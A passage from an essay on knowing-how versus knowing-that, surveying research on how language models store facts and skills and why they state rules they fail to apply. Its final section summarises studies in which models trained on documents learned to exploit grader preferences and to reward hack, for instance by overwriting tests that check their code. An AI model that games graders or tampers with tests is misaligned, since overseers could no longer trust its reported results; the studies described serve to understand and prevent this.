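That requires knowing which program he runs, and correct performance does not show this, since Pavese's two multiplying machines give the same answers by different programs. It is also debatable whether following a rule amounts to knowing it. In 2003 McLeod and a colleague simulated the evolution of small neural networks that "ran" to catch a ball. After about 50 generations the successful networks kept the angle of gaze rising at a decreasing rate, as people do. Their weights produced behaviour that fits the rule, but the rule was not written anywhere in them. Reed and colleagues are willing to call this knowledge in the human case. Shanks and St. John would not count it as implicit knowledge, since nobody would expect people to report the strengths of the connections in their brains.

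Intellectualists can also reply that Stanley's boxer does state what he knows, by throwing a few punches and saying "this is how". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a person may not be able to point to a whole way of doing something, because he performs only part of it on any one occasion. The boxer's punches, for example, do not show what he would do if his opponent switched stance.

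The ball players pose a harder problem than the boxer, because they deny what they do. Brownstein and Michaelson (2016), in *Doing without believing*, discuss people who know how to do something but do not believe that their actual method is a way for them to do it. If knowledge requires belief, such people lack the factual knowledge that intellectualists identify with know-how. Intellectualists could say that a batter implicitly believes her eyes should jump ahead of the ball, despite her stated belief that they should stay on it. Brownstein and Michaelson doubt that the usual reasons for positing implicit beliefs apply here.

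The objection seems right if the batter must have a belief about her eyes, since a recording of her eye movements would surprise her and she would say it taught her something about how she bats. But an intellectualist can say that she needs only to believe that *this* is a way for her to hit the ball, where "this" refers to her whole performance, including her eye movements. She can believe that while misdescribing part of what she does, just as someone can recognise a tune and be wrong about its rhythm.

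This lets her belief count as true, but a spectator who points at her can believe the same truth and still be unable to bat, like the beginner at the poolside who can't swim. Intellectualists therefore still need a practical way of grasping that truth, and the batter couldn't tell us what it is through anything she said about her eyes.

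## Facts and skills in the weights of language models

Nobody can work out how a batter hits a ball by examining her brain, and her own description may be wrong. Researchers can, however, read every weight in a language model, change some of them and run the model again. They have used this access to investigate whether a network stores facts separately from skills. Some analyse the parts of a trained model, while others build models that must store facts separately from the start.

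### Locating and editing single facts

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers with two parts each. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so that what the model computes at the word "it" can depend on an earlier noun. The feed-forward part works on each position separately and usually contains most of the weights. In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that this part acts as a store of keys and values. Leaving out minor terms, it turns an input *x*, which is a list of numbers, into

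FF(*x*) = *f*(*xK*<sup>T</sup>)*V*

Each row of the matrix *K* is a key, and *xK*<sup>T</sup> measures how well the input *x* matches each key. The function *f* suppresses weak matches. The layer then adds up the rows of *V*, called values, each weighted by how well its key matched.

In a model with 16 layers, Geva and colleagues found that keys in the lower layers tended to respond to surface patterns, such as texts ending in a particular word, while keys in the upper layers tended to respond to topics, such as television programmes. This key-value format suits facts, but it could also store grammar. For example, one key could respond to Turin, with a value that makes "Italy" more likely, and another could respond to plural nouns and favour plural verbs.

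A year later Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for where GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, stores individual facts. They gave it the beginning of a sentence about where the Space Needle is and added random noise to the activations for "Space Needle", so that it no longer predicted "Seattle". Then they restored the original activations at one position and layer at a time to see when "Seattle" came back. Restoring the feed-forward activations in the middle layers, at the end of the subject's name, had a large effect. By changing feed-forward weights in the middle layers, they could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even when the question was reworded.

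Peter Hase and colleagues tested in 2023 whether this kind of tracing helps engineers choose which layer to edit. They found that the strength of the tracing signal in a layer barely predicted how well an edit to that layer worked, and that edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little. A successful edit shows that changing a layer can change the answer, but not that the fact was stored there.

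### What makes a stored fact usable

Facts in the weights can be hard to use. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. The models could name the work when given the composer, but when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, they were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one. GPT-4 had similar trouble with real people. It named a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity in only 33%.

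This happens because training on text that puts the composer's name first teaches the model to predict the title from the name, but doesn't make the name more likely after the title. If the same sentence is in the context, models can easily answer in either direction. By the standard of Anderson's theory, the weights store the link between composer and title more like a one-way rule than a fact. But people also know some facts in only one direction, such as the order of the alphabet.

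A model can also store a text without being able to answer questions about it. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2023) trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught them to answer questions about half of the people and then tested them on the other half. Models trained on one biography per person could reproduce the biographies but answered only about 10% of the questions correctly. Models trained on five biographies per person, with varied wording and sentence order, answered more than 95% correctly. The single-biography models resemble Ryle's man who can only recite the distance from Oxford to Henley.

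Skills also benefit from varied training examples. In *Internalized Experience*, Long, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on records of tasks with fixed rules, including the block-stacking puzzles that Winograd and others used in the 1970s. They then tested whether it could identify which actions the rules allow in new situations. Taking the records from 1,600 starting examples instead of 50, with the same number of training steps, raised accuracy from 39.0% to 61.8% in artificial worlds and by 18 percentage points in the block puzzles.

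Learning more rules at once made each rule harder to learn. When Long and colleagues trained a model on five kinds of action, it predicted the results of those actions correctly 98.7% of the time. When they trained it on 20 kinds for the same number of steps, it scored 47.7% on the same questions about the original five. The model presumably got less practice on each kind of action, which may explain part of the drop.

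### Which texts a model learns from

Instead of looking for facts and skills in the weights, researchers can ask which training texts a model's answers depend on. They could find out exactly by removing a document and training the model again, but this is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated the effect with a formula:

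*I*(*d*) = −∇*f*(*θ*)<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*d*, *θ*)

Here *θ* is the model's weights, *L*(*d*, *θ*) is the loss on document *d*, and *f* is the log probability the model gives its answer. The symbol ∇ means the rate of change with respect to each weight, and *H* describes how the total loss curves around the trained weights. The term −*H*<sup>−1</sup>∇*L* estimates how the weights would shift if the document counted slightly more in training. Multiplying it by ∇*f* estimates how much that shift would change *f*.

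They applied the formula to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and 5 million documents from their training text. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, which asked for things like the value of (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points. For the factual questions, the answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger, which was asked more obscure questions. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero.

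Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question usually influenced the answers to the others too, while documents that mattered for one factual question were mostly irrelevant to the rest. Many of the influential documents for slopes explained the method. One was computer code that calculates (*y*<sub>2</sub> − *y*<sub>1</sub>) / (*x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>). Code was much more common among the influential documents for mathematics than in the training text as a whole.

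Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models apply methods learned from many documents rather than retrieve solutions. The 5 million sampled documents were a small part of the training text, so the models might still have copied solutions from pages outside the sample. But the sample contained intermediate steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, and the documents with those steps were not among the most influential. Questions that merely looked like the mathematical ones mostly did not share influential documents, though the format of the written steps explains some of the overlap.

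These results are good evidence that one document can help with many problems of the same type. They are not evidence of a general reasoning skill, because the documents that helped with slopes did not generally help with other kinds of problem. They also do not separate facts from skills, because a page that gives the formula for a slope states a fact about how to find one, and a model can apparently get better at finding slopes by learning to predict such pages.

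### Cutting a network by its curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited a model's weights to remove passages it recites word for word, then tested what else the model lost. Their method sorts the contents of the weights by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change. If a combination of weights has curvature *h*, moving a small distance *δ* along it raises the loss by about ½*hδ*<sup>2</sup>.

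When a model has memorised a passage, small changes to certain weights can ruin its predictions for that passage, so the loss for that passage curves sharply in the directions of those changes. Averaged over many texts, however, the loss curves less in these directions than in directions that many texts depend on. Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 passages, and each depends on its own direction, with a curvature of 100 for that passage and 0 for the others. Each of these directions then has an average curvature of only 0.1, while a direction with a curvature of 2 for every passage has an average of 2. Low average curvature therefore suggests that few texts depend on a direction.

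Computing the curvature for every pair of weights would take too long, so they used an approximation called K-FAC. For a matrix of weights *W*, it is

*F* ≈ *G* ⊗ *A*, where *G* = E[*gg*<sup>T</sup>] and *A* = E[*aa*<sup>T</sup>]

Here *a* is the list of activations that enter the matrix, and *g* records how the loss would change with each of its outputs. E stands for the average, which they took over about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and ⊗ multiplies every entry of *G* by the whole of *A*. Standard algebra splits *G* into perpendicular directions *u*<sub>i</sub> with strengths *λ*<sub>i</sub>, and *A* into directions *v*<sub>j</sub> with strengths *μ*<sub>j</sub>. The weights then become a sum of components:

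*W* = Σ *C*<sub>ij</sub> *u*<sub>i</sub>*v*<sub>j</sub><sup>T</sup>, where *C*<sub>ij</sub> = *u*<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup>*Wv*<sub>j</sub>

Each component responds to the pattern *v*<sub>j</sub> in the input by producing the pattern *u*<sub>i</sub> in the output, and its curvature is about *λ*<sub>i</sub>*μ*<sub>j</sub>. To edit the matrix, they kept just enough of the highest-curvature components to make up a chosen share of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. For example, if *G* has strengths 4 and 1 and *A* has strengths 3 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. An edit that keeps 60% of the curvature keeps only the first component.

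They studied OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. Before removing anything, they compared its activations on passages it could recite with its activations on ordinary text. At the input to one late feed-forward layer, the 50% of directions with the lowest curvature responded 23.1% more strongly to the recited passages. The 10% of directions with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text.

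They then edited three neighbouring layers, keeping 60% of the curvature in each matrix they changed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the edit on some of their tests.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting passages from the training text | 99.9 | 3.4 |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 |
| Factual questions from memory (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 |
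| Trivia questions from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 |
| Arithmetic with several steps | 29.2 | 11.6 |
| Trivia questions with a source to read | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 86.3 | 85.4 |
| Putting three objects in order from clues | 56.4 | 60.8 |
| Evaluating expressions with "and", "or" and "not" | 76.4 | 81.2 |

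The edited model could still use facts given in its context, but it was worse at recalling facts from its weights. Its arithmetic declined more than its factual recall. In one problem about sheep, it wrote the same steps as the original model, up to 20 + 80 + 160, but then gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

If the edit had separated facts from skills, arithmetic should have survived. One could reply that the model remembers sums as facts, as a child remembers that 4 + 8 = 12. But it may instead calculate them with precise mechanisms that it uses for little else. Either explanation would account for the low curvature, and Merullo and colleagues leave open which is right.

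The edit also affected some facts more than others. The edited model did almost as well as before at naming a country's largest city, but its accuracy in naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% relative to the original. It could still complete "The capital of France is" and continue the opening of the United States Constitution. So the edit seems to have separated narrowly used machinery from widely shared machinery, with some facts and some skills in each group.

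The results for logic call for some caution. In a published example of an improvement, the model had to evaluate "False or not (True) and False", which is false. Both the original and the edited model wrongly evaluated "False or not (True)" as true. The edited model reached the correct answer only because it then wrote "and" where the original wrote "or". The edit also did some general damage, raising perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, from 19.0 to 22.8. Merullo and colleagues report no edit that ruins logic while sparing facts, so they have not found a double dissociation, and logic may just be less sensitive to damage in these layers.

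### Building the separation in

It may be impossible to cleanly separate memorised text from general abilities in a network that has already been trained. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained small models on children's stories, repeating 100 of the stories 128 times. They then tried to find and switch off the neurons (individual units of the feed-forward layers) that held the repeated stories. One method worked well when random strings of tokens replaced the natural text, but it left much of the memorised text in place when used on the stories. Another method made the models worse at predicting new stories. The researchers suggest that a model memorises a natural story partly with the same mechanisms it uses for stories in general.

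They also found that reserving some neurons for the repeated stories during training doesn't solve the problem. The other neurons learned less because they weren't trained on those stories, and they still came to rely on the reserved ones. Ghosal and colleagues had more success when they gave each repeated text its own set of extra neurons but trained the shared neurons on all the texts. Removing the extra neurons closed more than half of the gap between the loss on repeated texts and the loss on new ones, and the model predicted new text as well as an ordinary model. However, this method isolates particular texts rather than facts, and the same fact usually appears in many texts.

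Linxi Zhao and colleagues built limited-memory language models, which keep facts in a database outside the model. Each entry has a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Turin, country, Italy), and the model learns to write a query when it needs a fact. In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced these entries with short pieces of ordinary text, and replaced the written queries with the model's activations.

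The training text for their model has marks around each fact. In "Turin is a city in northern Italy", for instance, "Italy" might be marked. The model learns to produce the opening mark, which triggers a search for the closest match in the store, and the program inserts the result into the context. The usual loss leaves out the marked words:

*L* = −Σ<sub>t∉M</sub> log *p*(*x*<sub>t</sub> | *x*<sub><t</sub>)

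Here *M* is the set of positions inside marked facts, including the closing mark, so predicting "Italy" does not lower the model's loss. Another term in the loss trains the model to search for the right entry.

A model with 360 million weights and a store of about 240 million items from Wikipedia answered 31.4% of trivia questions correctly. An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text, answered 7.5% correctly, and a version of Zhao's model answered 15.6%. When Feldman and colleagues switched off the store, the first model's score fell to 6.0%. That model did about as well as the ordinary one on tests of language understanding. Its weights still held some facts, since without the store it completed 27.4% of factual statements in another test, compared with 46.3% for the ordinary model.

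This is the clearest separation so far, but it required labeling the facts in the text first. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled them in a small set of documents, following instructions about what counts as a fact, and smaller models learned to label the rest in the same way. The result shows that a network can leave most facts in a store once they are labeled, but not that it would separate the same facts without labels. A core this small also has little reasoning ability to preserve.

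A model can also fail to use a fact that is in the store. Forcing the model to search before it answered raised its scores by up to 9.3 points, so it sometimes failed to look for facts it could have found. Weatherson's Bob fails at his puzzle for the same reason.

In January 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a different design, called Engram. It adds a large table to the network and uses the last few tokens of the text to look up entries. The entries are lists of numbers that the model learns along with its other weights, so nobody has to mark facts, but people can't read the table. A model with 27 billion weights, including the table, scored 3.4 points higher than a model of the same size without it on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, and 5.0 points higher on a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

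When the researchers switched the table off, scores on factual tests fell to less than half their previous level, while reading comprehension scores stayed above 80% of theirs. The table evidently held much of what the model needed to answer factual questions. The gains in reasoning suggest that early layers are otherwise partly occupied with recognising names and set phrases, and that the table frees them for other processing.

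Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Decoder at Scale*, add a memory to a finished model without changing its weights. The memory is itself a language model. During its training, a search program finds places in the training text that resemble the current context and notes which tokens followed there, and the memory learns to predict those tokens without the search. The final prediction mixes the two models:

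*p* = (1 − *α*)*p*<sub>core</sub> + *αp*<sub>memory</sub>

If *α* is 0.3, and the core gives "Italy" a probability of 0.2 and the memory gives it 0.9, the combined probability is 0.41. Across 17 tests, adding a memory with 6.9 billion weights to a core with 410 million raised the average score from 29.86 to 37.34, slightly above the score of an ordinary model with 12 billion weights. Wei and colleagues conclude that long-term memory and reasoning do not have to share one set of weights.

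Their scores support this conclusion less strongly than the comparison suggests. An ordinary model with 6.9 billion weights already scores 36.30, and the memory began as a copy of that model and was then trained further. Most of the combined system's ability could therefore come from the memory. The core also keeps whatever facts it had. Many of the largest gains were on factual questions, but the memories also helped with working out what a pronoun refers to, which depends little on stored facts.

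*Mixture-of-Memories* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combines trained memories like this one with a list of questions and answers that anyone can extend without further training. For each token, a small network called a router sets how much the system relies on the core and on each trained memory. The router does not control the list, because a router trained while the list is empty learns to ignore it. A separate check tests whether a stored answer fits the question, and if it does, the system copies the answer. With one core of about 7 billion weights, the complete system raised the average score on factual questions by 15.6%. In this system, the trained memories hold whatever improves prediction in general, and only the list stores facts as separate entries.

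A model could also learn fewer facts in the first place. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a billion weights on 40 billion different tokens, hundreds of times fewer than many competitors use. The text consisted entirely of tasks and responses. The model runs its input repeatedly through two modules, one of which updates three times as often as the other. It scored 56.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 60.7% on MMLU. Qwen3.5 2B, a model twice its size, scored 34.2% on MATH and 64.5% on MMLU.

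Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that a compact core could do the reasoning while a separate store supplies the facts. But HRM-Text has no such store, and its training text was rich in mathematics. An ordinary transformer of the same size, trained on the same kind of text with the same amount of computation, scored 53.2% on MMLU and 48.4% on MATH. The new design therefore raised scores about as much on MMLU, which depends more on facts, as on MATH, which tests reasoning.

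### Looking up know-how

All these designs store facts outside the core and keep skill in it. In *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026) store procedures instead. They took a public collection of model-written solutions to problems in mathematics, science and programming, and had another model break each solution into smaller questions, each paired with a short description of how to answer it. This gave them 32 million pairs. For example, one pair might join the question of how to find the last digit of a large power with the advice to look for a repeating cycle.

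When a model starts a new problem, the program inserts a sentence into the model's reasoning that prompts it to search for a similar, more basic problem. The model writes a query, and the program finds the best matches and inserts one description as a hint. The model makes several attempts with different hints. The program discards the hints that tend to produce long attempts and prefers shorter attempts among the rest, since models often write more when they are unsure.

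Over three models and six tests, the average score rose from 50.0% to 58.0%. Part of this gain came from making several attempts and preferring the shorter ones, which gave an average of 53.3% without any hints. Adding pages from a Google search, without choosing among attempts, gave 51.1%. Pages from a large fixed collection of documents often made the models worse. For models that already reason well, instructions for the next step seem more useful than background information.

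The form of the instructions also mattered. The beginnings of complete solutions from the same collection mostly lowered scores, although they contained much of the same know-how. One model's average over three tests fell from 44.9% to 43.1% when Wu and colleagues stored one summary per solution instead of splitting each solution into smaller questions. Procedures from programming problems helped with mathematics more than procedures from mathematics problems did, perhaps because programmers often break a task into parts and check each one.

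So a system can store and look up know-how as it does facts, at least when someone has written it down. Wu and colleagues say the two kinds of entry differ in function, since a procedure may contain a theorem but also explains how to apply and check it. An intellectualist could call every entry a fact about how to solve a problem, but to use one, a model must already be able to carry out the steps, like a person reading instructions for changing a light bulb. The smallest models in the study had about 7 billion weights and could already solve many of the problems without written procedures, so it remains unclear how much skill a model needs before they help.

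## Language models that state a rule and fail to apply it

A language model can state a rule correctly and then break it. When a person does this, like Ryle's chess player who knows every maxim, we usually say they know the rule but lack the skill. That conclusion is less clear for a model, because the same failure could come from a missing ability, an unhelpful prompt or a badly scored test.

### Correct definitions, wrong examples

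The best-known evidence comes from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), which tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Each model defined a concept, then judged whether examples fit it, wrote new examples that met certain conditions, and edited examples so that they did or did not qualify.

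The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Yet when they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth, but used words that didn't rhyme when it tried to write in the scheme. When the researchers asked about the result, it seemed to recognise that the words didn't rhyme.

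Mancoridis and colleagues named such failures after Potemkin villages, façades that supposedly hid the lack of real houses. They represent a person's or model's understanding of a concept as a function *f* that labels every possible example as right or wrong, and the correct labelling as *f*\*. A "keystone" is a small set of questions that nobody who misunderstands the concept in a human way would get entirely right. Someone who thinks a haiku has 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for instance, will both define it wrongly and write incorrect ones. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers the whole keystone correctly although its *f* differs from *f*\*. Exams designed for people would then be poor tests of that model.

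Critics object that this is too generous to people, since students often memorise definitions they cannot use. Mancoridis and colleagues had no human comparison group, but they published examples of errors that they thought no person who understood the concept would make. They also tried a stricter keystone that required models to classify some examples correctly, and the models that passed it did only modestly better on further examples.

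Another criticism is that the reported failure rate for classification, 0.55, is easy to misread. The models were wrong 27.5% of the time, and the researchers doubled that figure so that guessing between yes and no would score 1. The doubling helps in comparing a model with chance, but it makes it harder to see that the models were wrong less often in classification than in writing or editing, where the researchers did not double the rates.

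Some of those errors are also debatable. For the psychological biases, the models judged 40 posts from an online forum, and the correct answer was the one most of three psychologists had given, so a model that agreed with a dissenting psychologist was marked wrong.

### Checking a model against itself

Mancoridis and colleagues also ran automated tests that need no outside judge. In one, a model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then said in a separate conversation whether it was an example of the concept. Again halving the doubled scores, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 30%. Models trained to reason at length before answering did so much less often, about 2% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini.

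In the other test, a model that had correctly answered an exam question wrote five related questions, gave right and slightly wrong answers to them, and then graded those answers. The grades differed from what they should have been about 31% of the time on average, and 33% for o3-mini. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also approve its own mistakes. However, a slip in arithmetic or a badly written question could produce the same disagreement in a model that understood the concept.

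A later study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), tested ten models on 491 concepts, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It scored how consistently each model agreed with itself, where 0 meant chance and 1 meant complete agreement. GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 when it judged its own valid examples, but 0.13 when it had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" was correct and then answer it. The low score does not show whether GPT-5.2 failed at rewriting the questions or at answering them.

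A model can also score high on consistency and be wrong, as the person who believes in 5-8-5 haiku would. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more consistent models repeated more medical errors that doctors had identified. Within a single model, though, consistency on a concept did not predict errors on it.

### Knowing what to do and doing something else

In research on decisions, the usual name for this mismatch is the "knowing–doing gap". Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured it in Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model, with a game in which each of several buttons pays a random reward and some pay more on average. A good player has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others. A standard rule, called UCB, handles this by giving each button a value, commonly

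value = average reward + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

where *t* is the total number of presses so far and *n* is the number for that button. Suppose that after 20 presses, the red button has paid 0.5 on average over 16 presses and the blue one 0.3 over 4. Their values are about 1.11 and 1.52, so the rule selects blue, which the player knows less about. A button that nobody has tried comes before all others.

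The researchers had the model write out the rule, calculate the values and act on them, for 50 presses in each of 64 games. The model calculated the right button 87% of the time. When it did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. In a separate experiment, the model did almost as well as the rule when it had to try every button at the start. Its main problem therefore seems to have been avoiding buttons it hadn't tried.

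Training can reduce the gap. *PaperGuide* (2026) describes the same kind of test on Qwen2.5-7B, before and after training it to read scientific papers efficiently. Correct reasoning led to the right action 41.6% of the time before training and 50.3% afterwards. But the reasoning was correct at only 13.7% of steps before and 16.5% after, so at most steps this small model failed to work out what to do.

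In *Scaffolding the Strategist*, Singh (2026) asked two OpenAI models about competition between businesses that choose where to locate and what to charge. In one version, two cafés compete for tourists who dislike walking. Some questions gave market data and asked the model to infer hidden facts, such as a rival's costs. Another model, GPT-5.2, judged whether each answer identified the right principle and whether it applied that principle correctly. GPT-4.1-mini identified the principle in 29.6% of its answers and never applied it correctly. The newer GPT-5-mini identified it in 37.0% and applied it correctly in 18.5%.

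When Singh told the models to state the principles, derive predictions and then decide, GPT-5-mini scored 25.9%, or seven of 27 answers, on both stating principles and applying them. Correct applications rose only from five to seven, while correct principles fell from ten to seven. Singh's results still list a gap of 14.8%, or four answers, down from eight without the instruction. These answers presumably had the right principle and the wrong application. The gap probably narrowed, but these numbers are too small to support Singh's conclusion that it closed.

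### The strongest models of late 2026

Newer models still sometimes fail to carry out rules they can identify. *ICLWorld* (2026) tests whether agents can learn a rule from their context and follow it, with three versions of the rule for each task. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 97.3% of questions about the rules for computer tasks before it acted. It then completed 48.6%, 48.6% and 75.7% of the tasks under the three versions, and only 37.8% under all three. Some of these failures may come from poor computer use rather than failure to apply the rule.

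*EnigmaForge* (2026) hides a problem in a story, so that a model has to find both the facts and the question. Claude Opus 5.5 had the second-best score for recovering facts, 0.919 out of 1, but succeeded in only 22.0% of cases when nobody told it the question. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 80.1%, and telling it the question made no difference. Success required getting every fact exactly right and choosing the correct action, so one wrong fact could make Claude Opus 5.5 fail. Even so, two models with strong factual scores can evidently differ greatly in how they use the facts.

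Other errors occur because a model has the wrong rule. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), models bid in auctions where the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to the bidder. GPT-5 made no bidding errors when it had formally derived its strategy. In 145 of its plans, Claude Sonnet 5 derived the rule for a different kind of auction, which is to bid (*n* − 1)/*n* of the item's value when there are *n* bidders. With five bidders and an item worth $50, that rule gives a bid of $40. Someone who saw only the bids could mistake this for a failure to apply the right rule.

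### Missing ability, unused ability or misleading test

Some models may be unable to carry out what they describe. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) attributes this to the design of language models, arguing that they develop separate pathways for describing a procedure and for executing it because they learn both as text to predict. GPT-4.1-mini fits this account fairly well, since it applied the right principle in only one of 135 answers across all of Singh's prompts.

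But the gap often shrinks when a model can work step by step. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares how well models judge answers with how well they list all the acceptable ones. On one type of problem, with reasoning switched off, listing lagged behind judging by 0.26 for GPT-5.1 and 0.08 for Claude Opus 4.8. Letting the models reason before answering closed the gap where there was a rule they could execute. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can also write its procedure as code and have another program run it. That solves the practical problem, but the model may still lack the ability on its own, just as someone with a calculator may be unable to do long division.

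In other cases, the model has the ability but the prompt does not trigger it. Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, collected science questions with mistakes in them. In one, Jake holds 561 clubs from a deck that has only 543, returns 111, and the model must say how many clubs are in the deck. GPT-4 answered 93, but when asked whether the question had a problem, it pointed out the contradiction. Across 1,000 questions, GPT-4 noticed the fault 34.9% of the time unprompted and 88.1% when asked. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 10.8% and 95.0%. However, every question was faulty, so a model that called all questions faulty would have scored 100%. Without sound questions for comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from models becoming readier to call any question faulty.

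Information can also be present in a model's activations without appearing in its answers. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a simple classifier trained on the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B separated dangerous medical cases from harmless ones almost perfectly, while the model's answers detected only 45.1% of the dangerous ones. The activations therefore differed between the two kinds of case, but the model may not have been able to use the difference.

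The clearest evidence of an unused ability comes from poker. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 estimate its chance of winning, state a betting rule and then decide. In one hand, it estimated a 42% chance and correctly stated a rule that required it to raise if the chance was above about 22%, but it called instead because the hand seemed weak. The model was too cautious in 99.5% of such errors, whereas a model that could not compare two numbers should err in both directions. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut these errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. The rule was crude, so some of the errors may have been sensible poker, but they still contradicted the rule the model had just stated.

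Wang also shows that a test can overstate how often a model acts against its own conclusion. A program that searched Claude Haiku 4.5's reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" classified 26.4% of its actions as mismatches, often because the model had mentioned an action before rejecting it. When the model had to mark its conclusion explicitly, the mismatch rate fell to 0.7%.

In other fields too, the size of the gap depends on how it is scored. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) examines cancer-treatment decisions and counts a gap when a model has the relevant knowledge but does not commit to a decision. The gap was 9.1% for Qwen 3.6-Plus and 3.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but Gemini's was smaller because it committed more readily, often to the wrong treatment. A grader can also make a gap look too small. In preliminary results from *InvestPhilBench*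 (Chen and Qu, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.932 overall for reconstructing the methods of well-known investors, but on a stricter measure that checks each step, the best models scored only about 0.77.

An experiment could separate the three explanations if it used rules whose answers nobody disputes. For rhyme, a pronouncing dictionary could settle which words qualify. Researchers could give the same new examples to models and to people who can define the concept. If the people failed as often as the models, or if better scoring removed the failures, the test would be at fault. If a general instruction to apply the stated rule removed the failures without making the model reject correct examples, the model must already have had the ability. If no such instruction helped but training on many examples did, the ability was probably missing. Improvement after only a few examples would not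 distinguish between these last two explanations, because the examples might merely show the model which of its abilities to use.

### Descriptions that turn into behaviour

In most of these tests, the rule is in the context when the model acts. A model might also act on a rule that appeared only in its training text. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues tested this in *Taken out of Context* by fine-tuning models on descriptions of invented chatbots. One description said that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, but the training text contained no examples of it doing so. When the researchers later gave the model an English question meant for Pangolin, the model could answer in German, although the context did not mention that language.

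This worked only if the training text repeated the description in many wordings, about 300 for each chatbot. Varied wording also made facts usable in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies. Larger versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA did better than smaller ones. The task was harder when models had to combine two facts, such as that a company called Latent AI made Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German.

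In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on invented documents saying that the automated graders used to train AI systems favour 52 odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. They then gave it examples of answers that exploited 47 of these preferences. The model also began to exploit the other five, which it knew only from the documents. The examples apparently taught it to give graders what they like, and it learned what they like from the documents.

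Descriptions of a behaviour can change what a model does even without demonstrations, but later training may weaken the effect. In 2025, Nathan Hu and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a trick instead of doing the task. The documents contained no demonstrations, yet the models became more likely to reward hack, for example by overwriting the tests meant to check their code. Further training of the kind companies use to make helpful assistants removed this behaviour, though some milder effects remained.

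In January 2026, Cameron Tice and colleagues reported a larger effect in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied how much of the text discussed the behaviour of AI systems. Adding documents about AI systems that behave well reduced how often a model chose harmful actions in written scenarios from 45% to 9%. Further training weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. However, stories about an AI system making a good choice are closer to examples than to a bare rule, and the tests measured choices in written scenarios rather than actions taken.

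A fact in training text can therefore change what a model does. But GPT-3 could already write German, and the models in the other experiments could already add an ingredient to a recipe or edit a file, so the descriptions only had to change when the models used these abilities, not give them new ones. A harder test would be to describe a newly invented cipher in the training text, without any encoded messages, and then ask the model to decode one.

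## What language models can report about their own workings

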